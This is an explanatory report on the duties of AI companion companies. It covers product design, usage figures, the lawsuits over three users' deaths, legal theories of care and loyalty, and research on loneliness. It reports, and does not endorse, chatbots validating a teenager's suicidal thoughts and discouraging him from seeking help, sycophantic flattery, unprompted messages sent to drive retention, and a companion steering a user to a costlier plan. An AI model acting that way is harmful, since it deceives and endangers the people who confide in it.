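# What companies that build AI companions owe their users: safeguards, limits on behaviour and understanding of context

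## What is an AI companion, and why did its makers' duties become an issue?

An AI companion is a chatbot that sustains a social or emotional relationship with a user over many conversations, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. People talk to companions as friends, romantic partners or confidants. Some use apps made for this, such as Replika and Character.AI, while others use a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which they may have first opened for something else, such as homework. The company that makes the companion decides how it talks, what it stores about the user and what happens when the user seems to be in danger.

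*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes how the duties of companies that make AI companions became an issue in about six months. Regulators had treated companion chatbots as a low-risk use of AI. Then several users died after long exchanges with chatbots, families sued, and between August and November 2025 Australia, California and New York all introduced enforceable rules.

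### A test that turns on capability

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the statute usually called SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". The statute's examples of meeting those needs are showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

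The test is what a chatbot is "capable" of, regardless of how it is marketed or how any particular customer uses it. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini therefore look like companion chatbots under California law, and legislative staff read the statute that way. *Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a follow-up bill, points out that many general chatbots speak in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. A committee analysis doesn't bind a court, but ChatGPT seems to meet every part of the definition.

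The exclusions don't obviously help a general chatbot either. SB 243 excludes bots that businesses and their customers use *only* for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. It also excludes video-game characters that can discuss nothing but the game, and stand-alone voice speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotion. An all-purpose assistant that will discuss both a spreadsheet and a divorce doesn't fit comfortably into any of these categories. New York's law has a slightly narrower definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that New York's definition refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and start conversations unprompted, while California's does not.

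### Dedicated apps and general chatbots

Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Nomi offer a relationship with a character as their product, whereas ChatGPT opens to an empty text box. The character has a stable personality, expresses affection and keeps a record of personal details. It often has a face and a voice, and some apps include romantic or sexual interaction.

In practice, the two kinds of product overlap. Fraser and colleagues report that people often begin with practical tasks and only later embrace the relationship. Loneliness may play a part, but on their reading of the research it is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use, and most users know they are not talking to a person. OpenAI has also helped blur the distinction. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted ChatGPT as able to "act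 like a friend".

For the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), researchers at Elon University surveyed American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. In the previous six months, 83% of them had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, a dedicated companion app. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted use of each product for any purpose. They also recruited people by asking about general chatbots, so they may have missed some who use only a dedicated app. But the gap is tenfold, so rules that covered only dedicated apps would probably miss most people who use AI in these ways.

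### How a companion is put together

Suppose a user tells her AI companion that her sister has stopped answering her calls. A language model writes the reply. This is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which fragment comes next. Its maker has then adjusted it to be helpful, using people's judgements of its answers. The adjustment has a known side effect called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

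The model itself contains nothing about this woman, so before it runs, the company's software builds a longer text around her message. The text begins with instructions that set a persona, including a name, a history, a way of speaking and perhaps the information that the character is her boyfriend. If the system has persistent memory, meaning that it uses information from past conversations in later ones, the software may then add saved notes that seem relevant, such as the sister's name or a quarrel at Christmas. The recent conversation and the new message come last. The model continues this text, and the continuation is the reply. Her sense of talking to a friend who remembers depends heavily on what the software added above her message.

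Safety filters usually run separately from the main model. Many are classifiers, models that sort messages, conversations or users into categories such as "at risk of self-harm". In some designs, one classifier checks the user's message before it reaches the main model, and another checks the draft reply before it reaches the user. If either detects a problem, the software can block the reply, replace it with a fixed one or show a crisis line's number. The main model has normally been trained on such subjects too, so a failure can start in either the filters or the model.

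If a user stays away for two days, the company's servers may have the model message her first, and she gets a notification on her phone. These unprompted messages strengthen the impression that somebody is there. They also prolong use, so a company that earns more from longer use has a reason to send them.

The company controls most of these parts. It trains or chooses the model, writes the outermost instructions, decides what memory can store, sets the filters and picks the default notification settings. If the company builds on another firm's model, some of the companion's behaviour comes from that supplier, but the company chose the supplier and can add its own filters.

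Users mainly control the persona, and many never change it. In the Elon survey, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality. Some products also let users inspect or switch off memory. Parents can have some control too. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that parents who link their account to their teenager's would be able to disable features including memory.

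On Character.AI, users write characters for other people to talk to, so a teenager may be confiding in a persona that neither he nor the company wrote. That makes blame harder to assign, but I am wary of concluding that the company is not responsible.

 The creator supplies a description, while the company supplies the model that acts on it and the filters that could stop the result.

### How many people use one

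Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on how a pollster words the question. Using a narrow measure, the Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of American adults surveyed in February 2026 use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, about one in five use them for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

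Using a broad definition, the Elon researchers classed 27% of adult internet users in the United States as companion users. The definition included people who used AI to amuse themselves, which two-thirds of the group had done. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI for companionship when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. A fifth of 27% is a little over 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4% despite the gap between the two surveys' headline figures.

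British figures show a similar pattern. The UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The figures suggest that perhaps one adult in twenty or twenty-five is a frequent user, while a much larger group uses AI this way occasionally. Even 4% of American adults is roughly ten million people.

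Figures for teenagers vary more. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI*. They found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. A few months earlier, the advocacy group Common Sense Media had found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions, as MediaPost reported in *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*. It is odd that more teenagers had tried companions than used any chatbot, but many may have tried one and stopped, or may have understood "companion" broadly. The lower figures are the safer guide to regular emotional use.

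The practice may be more common among young people outside the United States. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. In most of those countries, young people tended to rate the relationship as middling.

Children younger than the official minimum age also use chatbots. The most popular ones require users to be at least 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of American 9-year-olds have used a chatbot in their free time. That figure counts any such use, so it doesn't show how many children have formed a bond with one.

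In the Elon survey, 31% of the adults called their chatbot a friend, another 15% said the relationship was more complicated than that, and 24% said they would miss the chatbot a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters.

### Three deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after extensive, sometimes intimate and sexually explicit conversations with bots on Character.AI, the news site Futurism reported. Two lawsuits against Character.AI and Google, based partly on his case, allege that Character.AI released a negligent and reckless technology that emotionally and sexually abused several minors. Character.AI later announced a ban on users under 18.

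Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long use of ChatGPT during a period of acute distress. The legal complaint in the case alleges that over several months ChatGPT's replies validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him advice about methods. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeats these claims from a newsletter's account of the complaint. They are one side's case, though the complaint quotes from the chats.

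The Belgian case involves an adult, a father who died after exchanges with a companion on Chai. According to Fraser and colleagues, the exchanges reinforced his suicidal thinking. Of the three cases, this one has the least public detail available here, and it matters mainly because it shows that the worry extends beyond teenagers.

Fraser and colleagues call such incidents "sentinel events", a medical term for a single case serious enough to warrant investigation by itself. They see the same features recurring: emotionally intense exchanges, a chatbot that presents itself in human terms, replies that reinforce a harmful belief, and nothing to interrupt the conversation or bring in human help. Each could plausibly make a bad situation worse, and each involves something a company can change.

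The cases can't show how often this happens, or what caused any one death. People already close to suicide may seek out a chatbot because of their distress, and nobody can observe how the same months would have gone without it. Lawsuits also expose the worst conversations but not those that helped someone through a night. The count of known cases may also be missing some, because coroners and clinicians rarely record whether a person had been talking to an AI. Estimating how often this happens requires studies of users in general.

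### Safeguards, boundaries and contextual capability

Proposals for what companies should do about this fall into three groups. One is safeguards, which are measures in the product or the company meant to prevent or limit harm. For example, SB 243 requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. But some users may turn to AI to avoid such a referral. One person told the Elon researchers that AI is a place to "vent my suicidal feelings without fear of judgment or action".

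A boundary is a fixed limit on what the companion may say, claim or do. For example, the June 2026 version of SB 1119, California's follow-up bill, required operators to prevent a companion from discouraging a child from taking breaks. The bill became law that September (CalMatters, 2026). A company can write a boundary like this down in advance, and an outsider can check transcripts for breaches.

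Contextual capability, the ability to judge what a message means and what reply is safe from the user's situation, the whole conversation and earlier ones, is harder to write down. Say a 15-year-old tells a companion on Monday that he doesn't want to be alive, and on Friday mentions that he has found someone to take his dog. A filter applied only to Friday's message will miss the danger, which becomes clear only with Monday's message. Privacy rules can make those earlier messages unavailable. Under the June version of SB 1119, a child's chats would by default be deleted from the operator's systems within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to persistent memory.

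## Why might a company owe companion users more than an ordinary seller owes a customer?

An ordinary seller, such as a toaster maker, must take reasonable care that its products are safe and must not lie about them. Beyond that it may sell as many as it can, without asking whether a customer is lonely or would be better off without one. Four facts about AI companions might justify asking more of their makers. The harm is foreseeable, the company encourages reliance and profits from it, users are vulnerable in ways that change with their circumstances, and the company has far more power and knowledge than the user. Each of these also applies to some businesses that nobody thinks owe their customers anything special, so the case for a greater duty depends largely on how they combine.

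### Harm the company can foresee

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. Companies already have this duty when they design products, as Nonnecke explains in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (2026), and courts often expect precautions once a risk becomes foreseeable. Companies that build AI companions can hardly claim that they couldn't foresee the risk. Using OpenAI's own figures, Fraser and colleagues put the number of suicide-related conversations on ChatGPT at more than a million a week.

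But a company can foresee harm that it does not cause. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) points out that many people use chatbots and some people die by suicide, so some deaths will follow chatbot use whatever the chatbots do. A supermarket can also predict that some of its customers are in despair, and few people think it must go looking for them. A company that can foresee a crisis must keep its own product from making it worse, which is roughly what the toaster maker owes. To show that the company must also notice the crisis and help, we need some further fact about its relationship with the user.

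### Reliance the company invites

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that this greater obligation comes from the way companies design companions. Suppose a financial adviser spends months winning a client's trust. The client describes her fears and her family, and comes to depend on the adviser. The adviser then has obligations to her, even without a formal promise. If the adviser was following a firm's script for building intimacy, the firm has obligations too, because it designed the method, knew what it would produce and profited from the result. For a companion company, the script consists of persistent memory, a warm persona and attentive replies. Some companies acknowledge the aim in private. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training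 chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

A company might answer that its users know they are talking to software, and that it tells them so in the terms of service. Lange argues that the design encourages users to expect commitment and continuity whatever they believe about the machine. On this view, a line in the contract doesn't cancel those expectations, just as an adviser who has spent months cultivating a client's trust can't escape responsibility by adding a disclaimer. The point about disclaimers is more convincing than the claim about belief, because how far knowledge protects people is partly a psychological question and probably varies from user to user.

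Anyone who makes this argument also has to explain why other products don't create the same duty. Users are disappointed when office software fails, but the software never behaved as though it cared about them. Readers grow attached to characters whom a novelist controls completely, but those characters don't reply to readers or remember what they say.

General chatbots are a harder case, because someone who opens ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet and stays to talk about her divorce is confiding in it largely on her own initiative. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, considers three tests: what the company built the system for, how much disclosure and personalisation it invites, and how long it is meant to keep people coming back. A general assistant that someone has used for months, and that stores her personal history, meets all three. That seems right for a product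 with memory and unprompted messages, but less certain for a plain text box that someone opens once a month.

### Vulnerability that comes and goes

Fraser and colleagues treat vulnerability as something everybody experiences at times, depending on their health, their isolation and the support around them. They reject the division of users into a vulnerable group, mainly children and people with a mental illness, and a robust majority. A man who uses a companion for fun may come to rely on it every night after his wife dies. If anybody can become vulnerable in this way, a company can't meet its duty by checking ages at sign-up and assuming that every adult will be fine.

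Banks and pubs also have vulnerable customers, but users can tell an AI companion about their troubles. A widower's bank may see only that his spending has changed. If he tells his companion about the funeral, the company holds his account in his own words, and its system must reply to him.

This gives the company a chance to help that few sellers have, but to use it, the company has to watch the user. Lange acknowledges that an obligation to detect what users can't see in themselves also gives the company power over them.

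### Power and knowledge

Fraser and colleagues see power as the underlying problem and particular harms as symptoms of it. Companies gain from long, intimate use, while harms such as distress and isolation fall on users, families and public services. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the market rewards intimacy with attention, repeat custom and personal data. Many branches of law, including employment and consumer law, place obligations on powerful parties who benefit from the reliance of weaker ones, and Fraser and colleagues want the same for companion companies.

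The company's advantage in knowledge is just as large. Users can't inspect its training data, tests or monitoring. Lange adds that a user who reads her chats one exchange at a time is unlikely to notice a drift that took months, whereas the company could find the pattern across many users' data.

Power alone still doesn't establish a special duty. Lange notes that employers have great discretion over their workers' lives without owing them the loyalty that a trustee owes. Companion users also have some power. Fraser and colleagues recount that when OpenAI toned down ChatGPT's emotional features, users protested and the company restored them. But those users were pressing for more intimacy, and they learned no more about what the company knew. The imbalance matters mainly because it stops people from protecting themselves in a relationship that the company has encouraged them to rely on.

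Fraser and colleagues therefore propose a general, open-ended duty for providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They worry that a list of specific rules would become a box-ticking exercise. They say the United Kingdom first planned a broad duty of care for online platforms but ended up with fairly specific rules that shield any company that complies. Their proposal treats preventing harm and acting in users' best interests as a single duty, but the two can require different actions.

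### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Reasonable care doesn't mean preventing all harm. The classic attempt to say how much care is enough comes from an American judge, Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo of flour. Tugs nearby could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore and nobody was aboard to raise the alarm. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happened (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

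B < P × L

Suppose a companion company with a million users is considering an extra check that would review a user's past month of conversations before the companion answers a worrying message from that user.

- The check costs $2 million a year, so B is $2 per user.
- It cuts each user's yearly risk of serious injury from 8 in a million to 3 in a million. P is the difference, 5 in a million, because the check prevents only those injuries.
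- Each injury counts as a loss of $3 million, so P × L is $15 per user.

Since $2 is less than $15, the company owes its users the check. A start-up with 20,000 users that can't build the check for less than $500,000 would face a burden of at least $25 per user, so under the formula it wouldn't owe the check. Nonnecke says this flexibility should reassure small companies, since courts ask what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. It is less reassuring for the start-up's users, who face the same danger as everyone else. The start-up may still owe them a cheaper precaution, such as leaving out the feature that makes the check necessary.

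The sum also omits any comfort users lose because of the check, which would never appear in the company's accounts. Suppose the check often interrupts people who are in no danger, and 5% of the large company's users stop confiding in their companion as a result. If each loses comfort worth $300 a year, the average loss across all users is $15. This raises the burden to $17, more than the $15 it is weighed against, so the company no longer owes users the check.

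Hand allowed for losses of this kind. He wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so the attendant's freedom to go ashore counts too. But a court hears from the injured person's family and seldom from the many people who lost a little comfort.

Even with those losses included, enough small comforts can outweigh a death under the formula, which many people will find hard to accept. The formula also requires a value for P, which is hard to estimate when harm builds up over months with no single accident to count. And it leaves out the company's reasons for acting, which are central to the stronger duty.

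### Acting in the user's best interests

A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests ahead of their own within a particular relationship, as a lawyer must for a client. Balkin (2015) explains that professionals such as doctors and lawyers have these duties because they encourage clients to trust them, and clients can't easily monitor what they do. He argues that many online companies are in a similar position, because they invite users' trust while keeping their operations secret. He calls these companies "information fiduciaries", with special duties over what they learn about people, though these duties may be narrower than a doctor's.

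Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, apply a duty of loyalty to companion companies. They argue that telling users they are talking to a machine is not enough, and can even lead socially anxious people to trust it more and disclose more. The duty of loyalty they propose would require a company to ensure safety, respond to emergencies and prevent harmful dependence. Most of these are arguably requirements of reasonable care rather than loyalty.

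The two duties differ more clearly when money is involved. Suppose a woman asks her companion whether to pay $80 a year or $10 a month for a subscription. She has already said that she expects to stop after three months. The company has trained the companion to favour the annual plan, and it recommends that one.

A duty of reasonable care gives little reason to object to this advice. Nobody is hurt, the prices are accurate, and a careful salesman might say the same. A fiduciary could not give it, because it serves the adviser and costs her $50 more than she needs to spend. It would still be a breach if she changed her mind, stayed all year and ended up $40 better off. Lange compares this to a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. The trustee has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgement free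 of that conflict of interest.

A strict reading of this duty would change the business considerably. Lange describes an order of remedies in which a fiduciary must remove a conflict of interest if possible, keep it from affecting decisions if not, and stop the activity if neither works. An outsider can separate a financial adviser's commission from the advice. But if a company trains its model to keep people talking, its interest is built into the replies, and the only remedy left may be to stop training that way. Erickson (2026) takes a milder view in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* and would let a company pursue engagement as long as the user's interests come first.

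Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, fear that the "information fiduciary" label would make people complacent about the structural power of online platforms. They also argue, as quoted in LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, that Balkin's scheme would undercut directors' duties to shareholders, the principles of fiduciary law, or both. Erickson replies to a similar worry that law firms and medical practices could also call their duties infeasible, yet they manage. That is fair, but a law firm doesn't usually earn more when its clients grow fond of it, as a companion company can. The warning about complacency is a good reason to combine a fiduciary duty with specific rules, as Lange also does.

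Family law may be a better model than the professions. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Huntington to borrow principles from family law, which already deals with abuse in intimate relationships between people of unequal power.

### Adults' attachments and the risk of paternalism

Adults often form attachments that do them little good, to unkind partners, failing football clubs and people who have died, and a free society lets them. Barthold sees much criticism of AI as elitist because it assumes that other people can't be trusted with a new tool. The research that Fraser and colleagues review gives this view some support, since users often keep a companion alongside their human relationships and help set the terms of their relationship with it.

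The reply is that a duty binds the company and leaves users free to love what they like. It can also protect their choice, because a user who doesn't know that the company has tuned her companion's replies to keep her subscribing is choosing on bad information. This is a good argument against hidden tuning, but it doesn't apply to a user who understands the tuning and still wants a devoted, flattering companion for six hours a day. The company probably owes her honesty, an easy way to leave and help in an emergency, and not much more.

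Even a well-meaning company may start deciding how its users should live. For example, a companion that must serve a user's best interests might refuse to tell him which vape is best. Erickson thinks it should inform and warn him, as a good adviser would, and refuse only in egregious cases. Whether it should refuse depends on how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects other people.

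Lange goes further and treats some paternalism as a breach of fiduciary duty. For example, a company might make its assistant challenge people more often because it thinks this is good for them, even though it expects to lose engagement. Lange holds that the company still wrongs users who signed up for a different assistant, even if it openly explains the change and is right about what is good for them. On this view, the company should offer the new behaviour as a setting where possible. Lange makes exceptions for legal requirements, preventing abuse and protecting children.

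This limit is useful but hard to apply when someone's judgement is failing. A man in a suicidal crisis may ask his companion to stop mentioning a helpline, and most people would want the company to override that request. Lange concedes that the company must itself judge whether a user is expressing a real preference or no longer understands his own condition, and suggests that independent reviewers check such judgements.

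Some people also find talk of protection insulting. Barthold suggests that contempt for AI companionship may one day look like intolerance toward those who rely on it. Fraser and colleagues favour strong duties but share part of this concern. They warn against treating users as ill and observe that people don't usually call comparable bonds between humans dependency.

However, a company can owe users a duty of care without assuming they are unwell, just as carmakers fit seat belts without judging drivers' character. A clumsy safeguard is more likely to insult users, such as a classifier that marks a woman "at risk" because she said a warm goodnight to her companion.

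### Unlimited liability and free speech

A company that can't tell what it may be liable for may withdraw a useful product or make it worse. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025) argues that terms such as "duty of care" and "duty of loyalty" are vague and have no case law behind them in this context, so companies may overcorrect and make companions harder to use for minors or for everyone. The comfort users would lose is the same loss missing from the Hand example, and it is easy to overlook because companies are hardly ever sued for withholding comfort, while they do risk a lawsuit if they fail to prevent a death.

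Nonnecke answers that safety rules didn't destroy the car and toy industries, so regulation need not kill an industry. But a car maker can test a car by crashing it into a wall, and there is no equally settled test for a companion's reply to a grieving man. Fraser and colleagues propose that regulators and companies develop guidance together, with reasonableness as the outer limit. Following the guidance would not be enough to protect a company from liability, so some of the uncertainty would remain. Treating compliance as strong but not conclusive evidence of care might be a workable compromise.

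If users can only sue after they are harmed, their claims may be worth little against a company with no money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Barthold also raises an objection under the US Constitution. The First Amendment protects Americans' right to receive information and companies' right to make editorial choices, which Barthold thinks include how they train a model. In 1959, the Supreme Court refused to let a city hold a bookseller strictly responsible for every book in his shop, because he would stock fewer books and the public would lose access to them. A vague duty on AI companies could similarly restrict what chatbots can discuss. Courts have not settled the matter. In a case against Character.AI, the judge let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech but declined at that stage to hold that chatbot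 output is protected, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*.

Balkin partly answers the speech objection by arguing that governments can enforce fiduciary duties through privacy rules without violating the First Amendment. Such rules would help against a company that sells a user's confessions to advertisers, but they would do much less about what a companion may tell the user. Barthold accepts that a narrow law could ban false claims of a professional licence and deception that induces reliance. The objection is therefore strongest against rules about what a companion says, and weaker against duties to secure private data or keep trained staff available for emergencies. In any case, the First Amendment limits only what governments may require, so a company can owe its users things that no legislature could force it to provide.

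## What do companions do to the people who use them?

Research findings partly determine what a companion company can be expected to foresee. For adults, the effects researchers have found are milder than the harms alleged in lawsuits. A short chat with a companion relieves loneliness for a while. Randomised trials lasting three or four weeks show little average change in wellbeing, although some users grow attached. Year-long studies link social use of chatbots to loneliness or lower wellbeing, but can't establish the direction of cause. There are many troubling accounts involving teenagers, but little evidence of how common such experiences are.

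### Relief after a conversation

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, paid online participants spent 15 minutes either chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from about 34 to 27 among the 54 people who talked to the companion, and from 38 to 31 among the 46 who talked to a stranger. It rose by 5 points among those who did nothing, and YouTube made no clear difference. The groups were small because about half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check, which many seem to have found confusing. The results were similar when the researchers stopped excluding people for failing it.

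They then ran a week-long version, in which 314 people completed seven daily chats while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by about 6 points in an average session, an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.20, which is small by convention. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If two groups differ by 0.20, the average member of the better-off group is doing better than about 58% of the other group.

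The relief didn't clearly build up over the week. Loneliness also fell in the comparison group, at least as fast as among the people chatting. After an especially large drop on the first day, each chat seems to have reduced loneliness temporarily by about the same amount. The researchers measured this effect immediately after the chat, and participants knew that loneliness was the subject, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. More people dropped out of the chatting group (23% against 14%), though including the dropouts gave similar results.

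*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) attributes the relief in these experiments to users' sense of being heard, and reports that the companion helped more than journaling did. In another trial, however, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot, interact with another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions, so the comparison may be a little unfair to the chatbot.

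Some benefits do extend beyond the chat. The same paper describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion reported better wellbeing than students without the app. Dunn has also found that people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to then have it with the real person. In both cases the chatbot had a fairly specific purpose, so these results may not apply to a companion designed only to keep someone company.

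### Why lonely users don't prove that companions cause loneliness

Surveys of existing users are less encouraging. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI and collected chat logs from 237 of them. People who gave companionship as their main reason for using it reported lower wellbeing, with a coefficient of −0.48 (95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The link was stronger among people who used it intensively or disclosed a lot to it. Across all users, however, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing. Much also depends on who counts as a companion user, since only 12% chose companionship as their main purpose but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their chatbot.

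The survey also found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, which makes the result on wellbeing hard to interpret. In an invented town of 1,000 adults, 100 are very lonely, scoring 60 out of 100 for loneliness, and the other 900 score 30. Half of the very lonely people and a tenth of the rest start using a companion, which lowers each user's score by 5 points. In a survey, the 140 users would then average about 36 and the 860 non-users about 32, so the users would look lonelier even though the companion had helped every one of them.

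The survey's comparison mixes two quantities:

difference between users and non-users = effect on users + difference that existed already

In the town, that is 4 = −5 + 9. A survey shows only the 4, so a reader who mistakes it for the effect, which is −5, gets even the direction wrong. The error can also be in the opposite direction if unusually sociable people try companions out of curiosity.

Researchers can partly address this problem by following the same people to see which change comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. The sample was 2,149 people, of whom 979 completed all four surveys, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). People who felt more emotionally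 isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use had increased also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. Isolation and social use of chatbots may therefore each increase the other.

The evidence that chatbot use makes people feel more isolated is weaker than the evidence for the reverse. It rests on a single question about isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict lower connection. They call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Isolation that follows chatbot use may also have another cause. A man who loses his job might start chatting in spring and feel isolated by autumn because he lost the job. The researchers asked about events such as breakups and house moves, but no questionnaire can cover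 everything that might make someone lonely.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing at the end. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who were still using it intensively spent less time with people in person and reported lower wellbeing. To estimate the size of this indirect link, the researchers multiplied its two steps:

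−0.17 (intensity to time with people) × 0.14 (time with people to wellbeing) ≈ −0.02

Someone whose use is one standard deviation more intense than average would be expected to have wellbeing 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, which is a tiny difference. The researchers measured time with people only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether using the companion reduced time with friends or whether that time had already fallen.

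### Trials lasting three or four weeks

Random assignment deals with the 9 in the example above. If a coin toss decides who uses the companion, the two groups should start out about equally lonely, and any later difference is probably due to the companion. The result still depends heavily on what the group without the companion does instead.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) comes closest to testing an ordinary companion app. The researchers randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with only about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as d = 0.2. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects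 on their relationships, but this perception wasn't randomly assigned, so, as with survey findings, it may not have caused the larger effects.

In a larger trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI gave 981 adults one of nine set-ups of ChatGPT to use for at least five minutes a day over 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). The set-ups combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. Differences between the set-ups were small and mixed. Personal conversations left people a little lonelier than open-ended ones (by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4) but less emotionally dependent on the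 chatbot.

The trial's most worrying result is that participants who spent more time chatting each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned which version people got, but participants chose how long to talk, so the trial doesn't show that longer use caused this. Someone having a bad month may well talk for longer. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, so we can learn little from the trial about someone who spends every evening with a companion.

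How a chatbot talks may matter more than whether someone uses one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none, for three weeks. Afterwards, people who had used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social lives than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), though they spent just as much time with other people. Their standard of comparison seems to have changed, because the chatbot made them feel nearly as well understood as their friends and family did.

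Ibrahim and colleagues had labelled social satisfaction an exploratory measure in advance, so another team should replicate the result before anyone relies on it heavily. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery could do the most harm. In a separate experiment, 55% of 500 people preferred the sycophantic version after trying all three, mostly because they felt it understood them best. User preference may therefore push companies toward the version that leaves users less satisfied with other people.

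Most of these trials give a chatbot to people who might never have chosen to use one, so we can learn little from them about people who have used one for years. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead had 625 regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants, one group for 14 days and the other for one day. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a follow-up survey.

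About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result isn't about companionship. Without ChatGPT, some of them asked relatives or colleagues for help instead, and a companion might displace human contact in a different way. Everyone also knew which group they were in and had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which someone deeply attached to a companion might refuse. A similar trial with willing companion users would still be very useful, provided the researchers had a plan for anyone who found the break distressing.

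### Attachment without benefit

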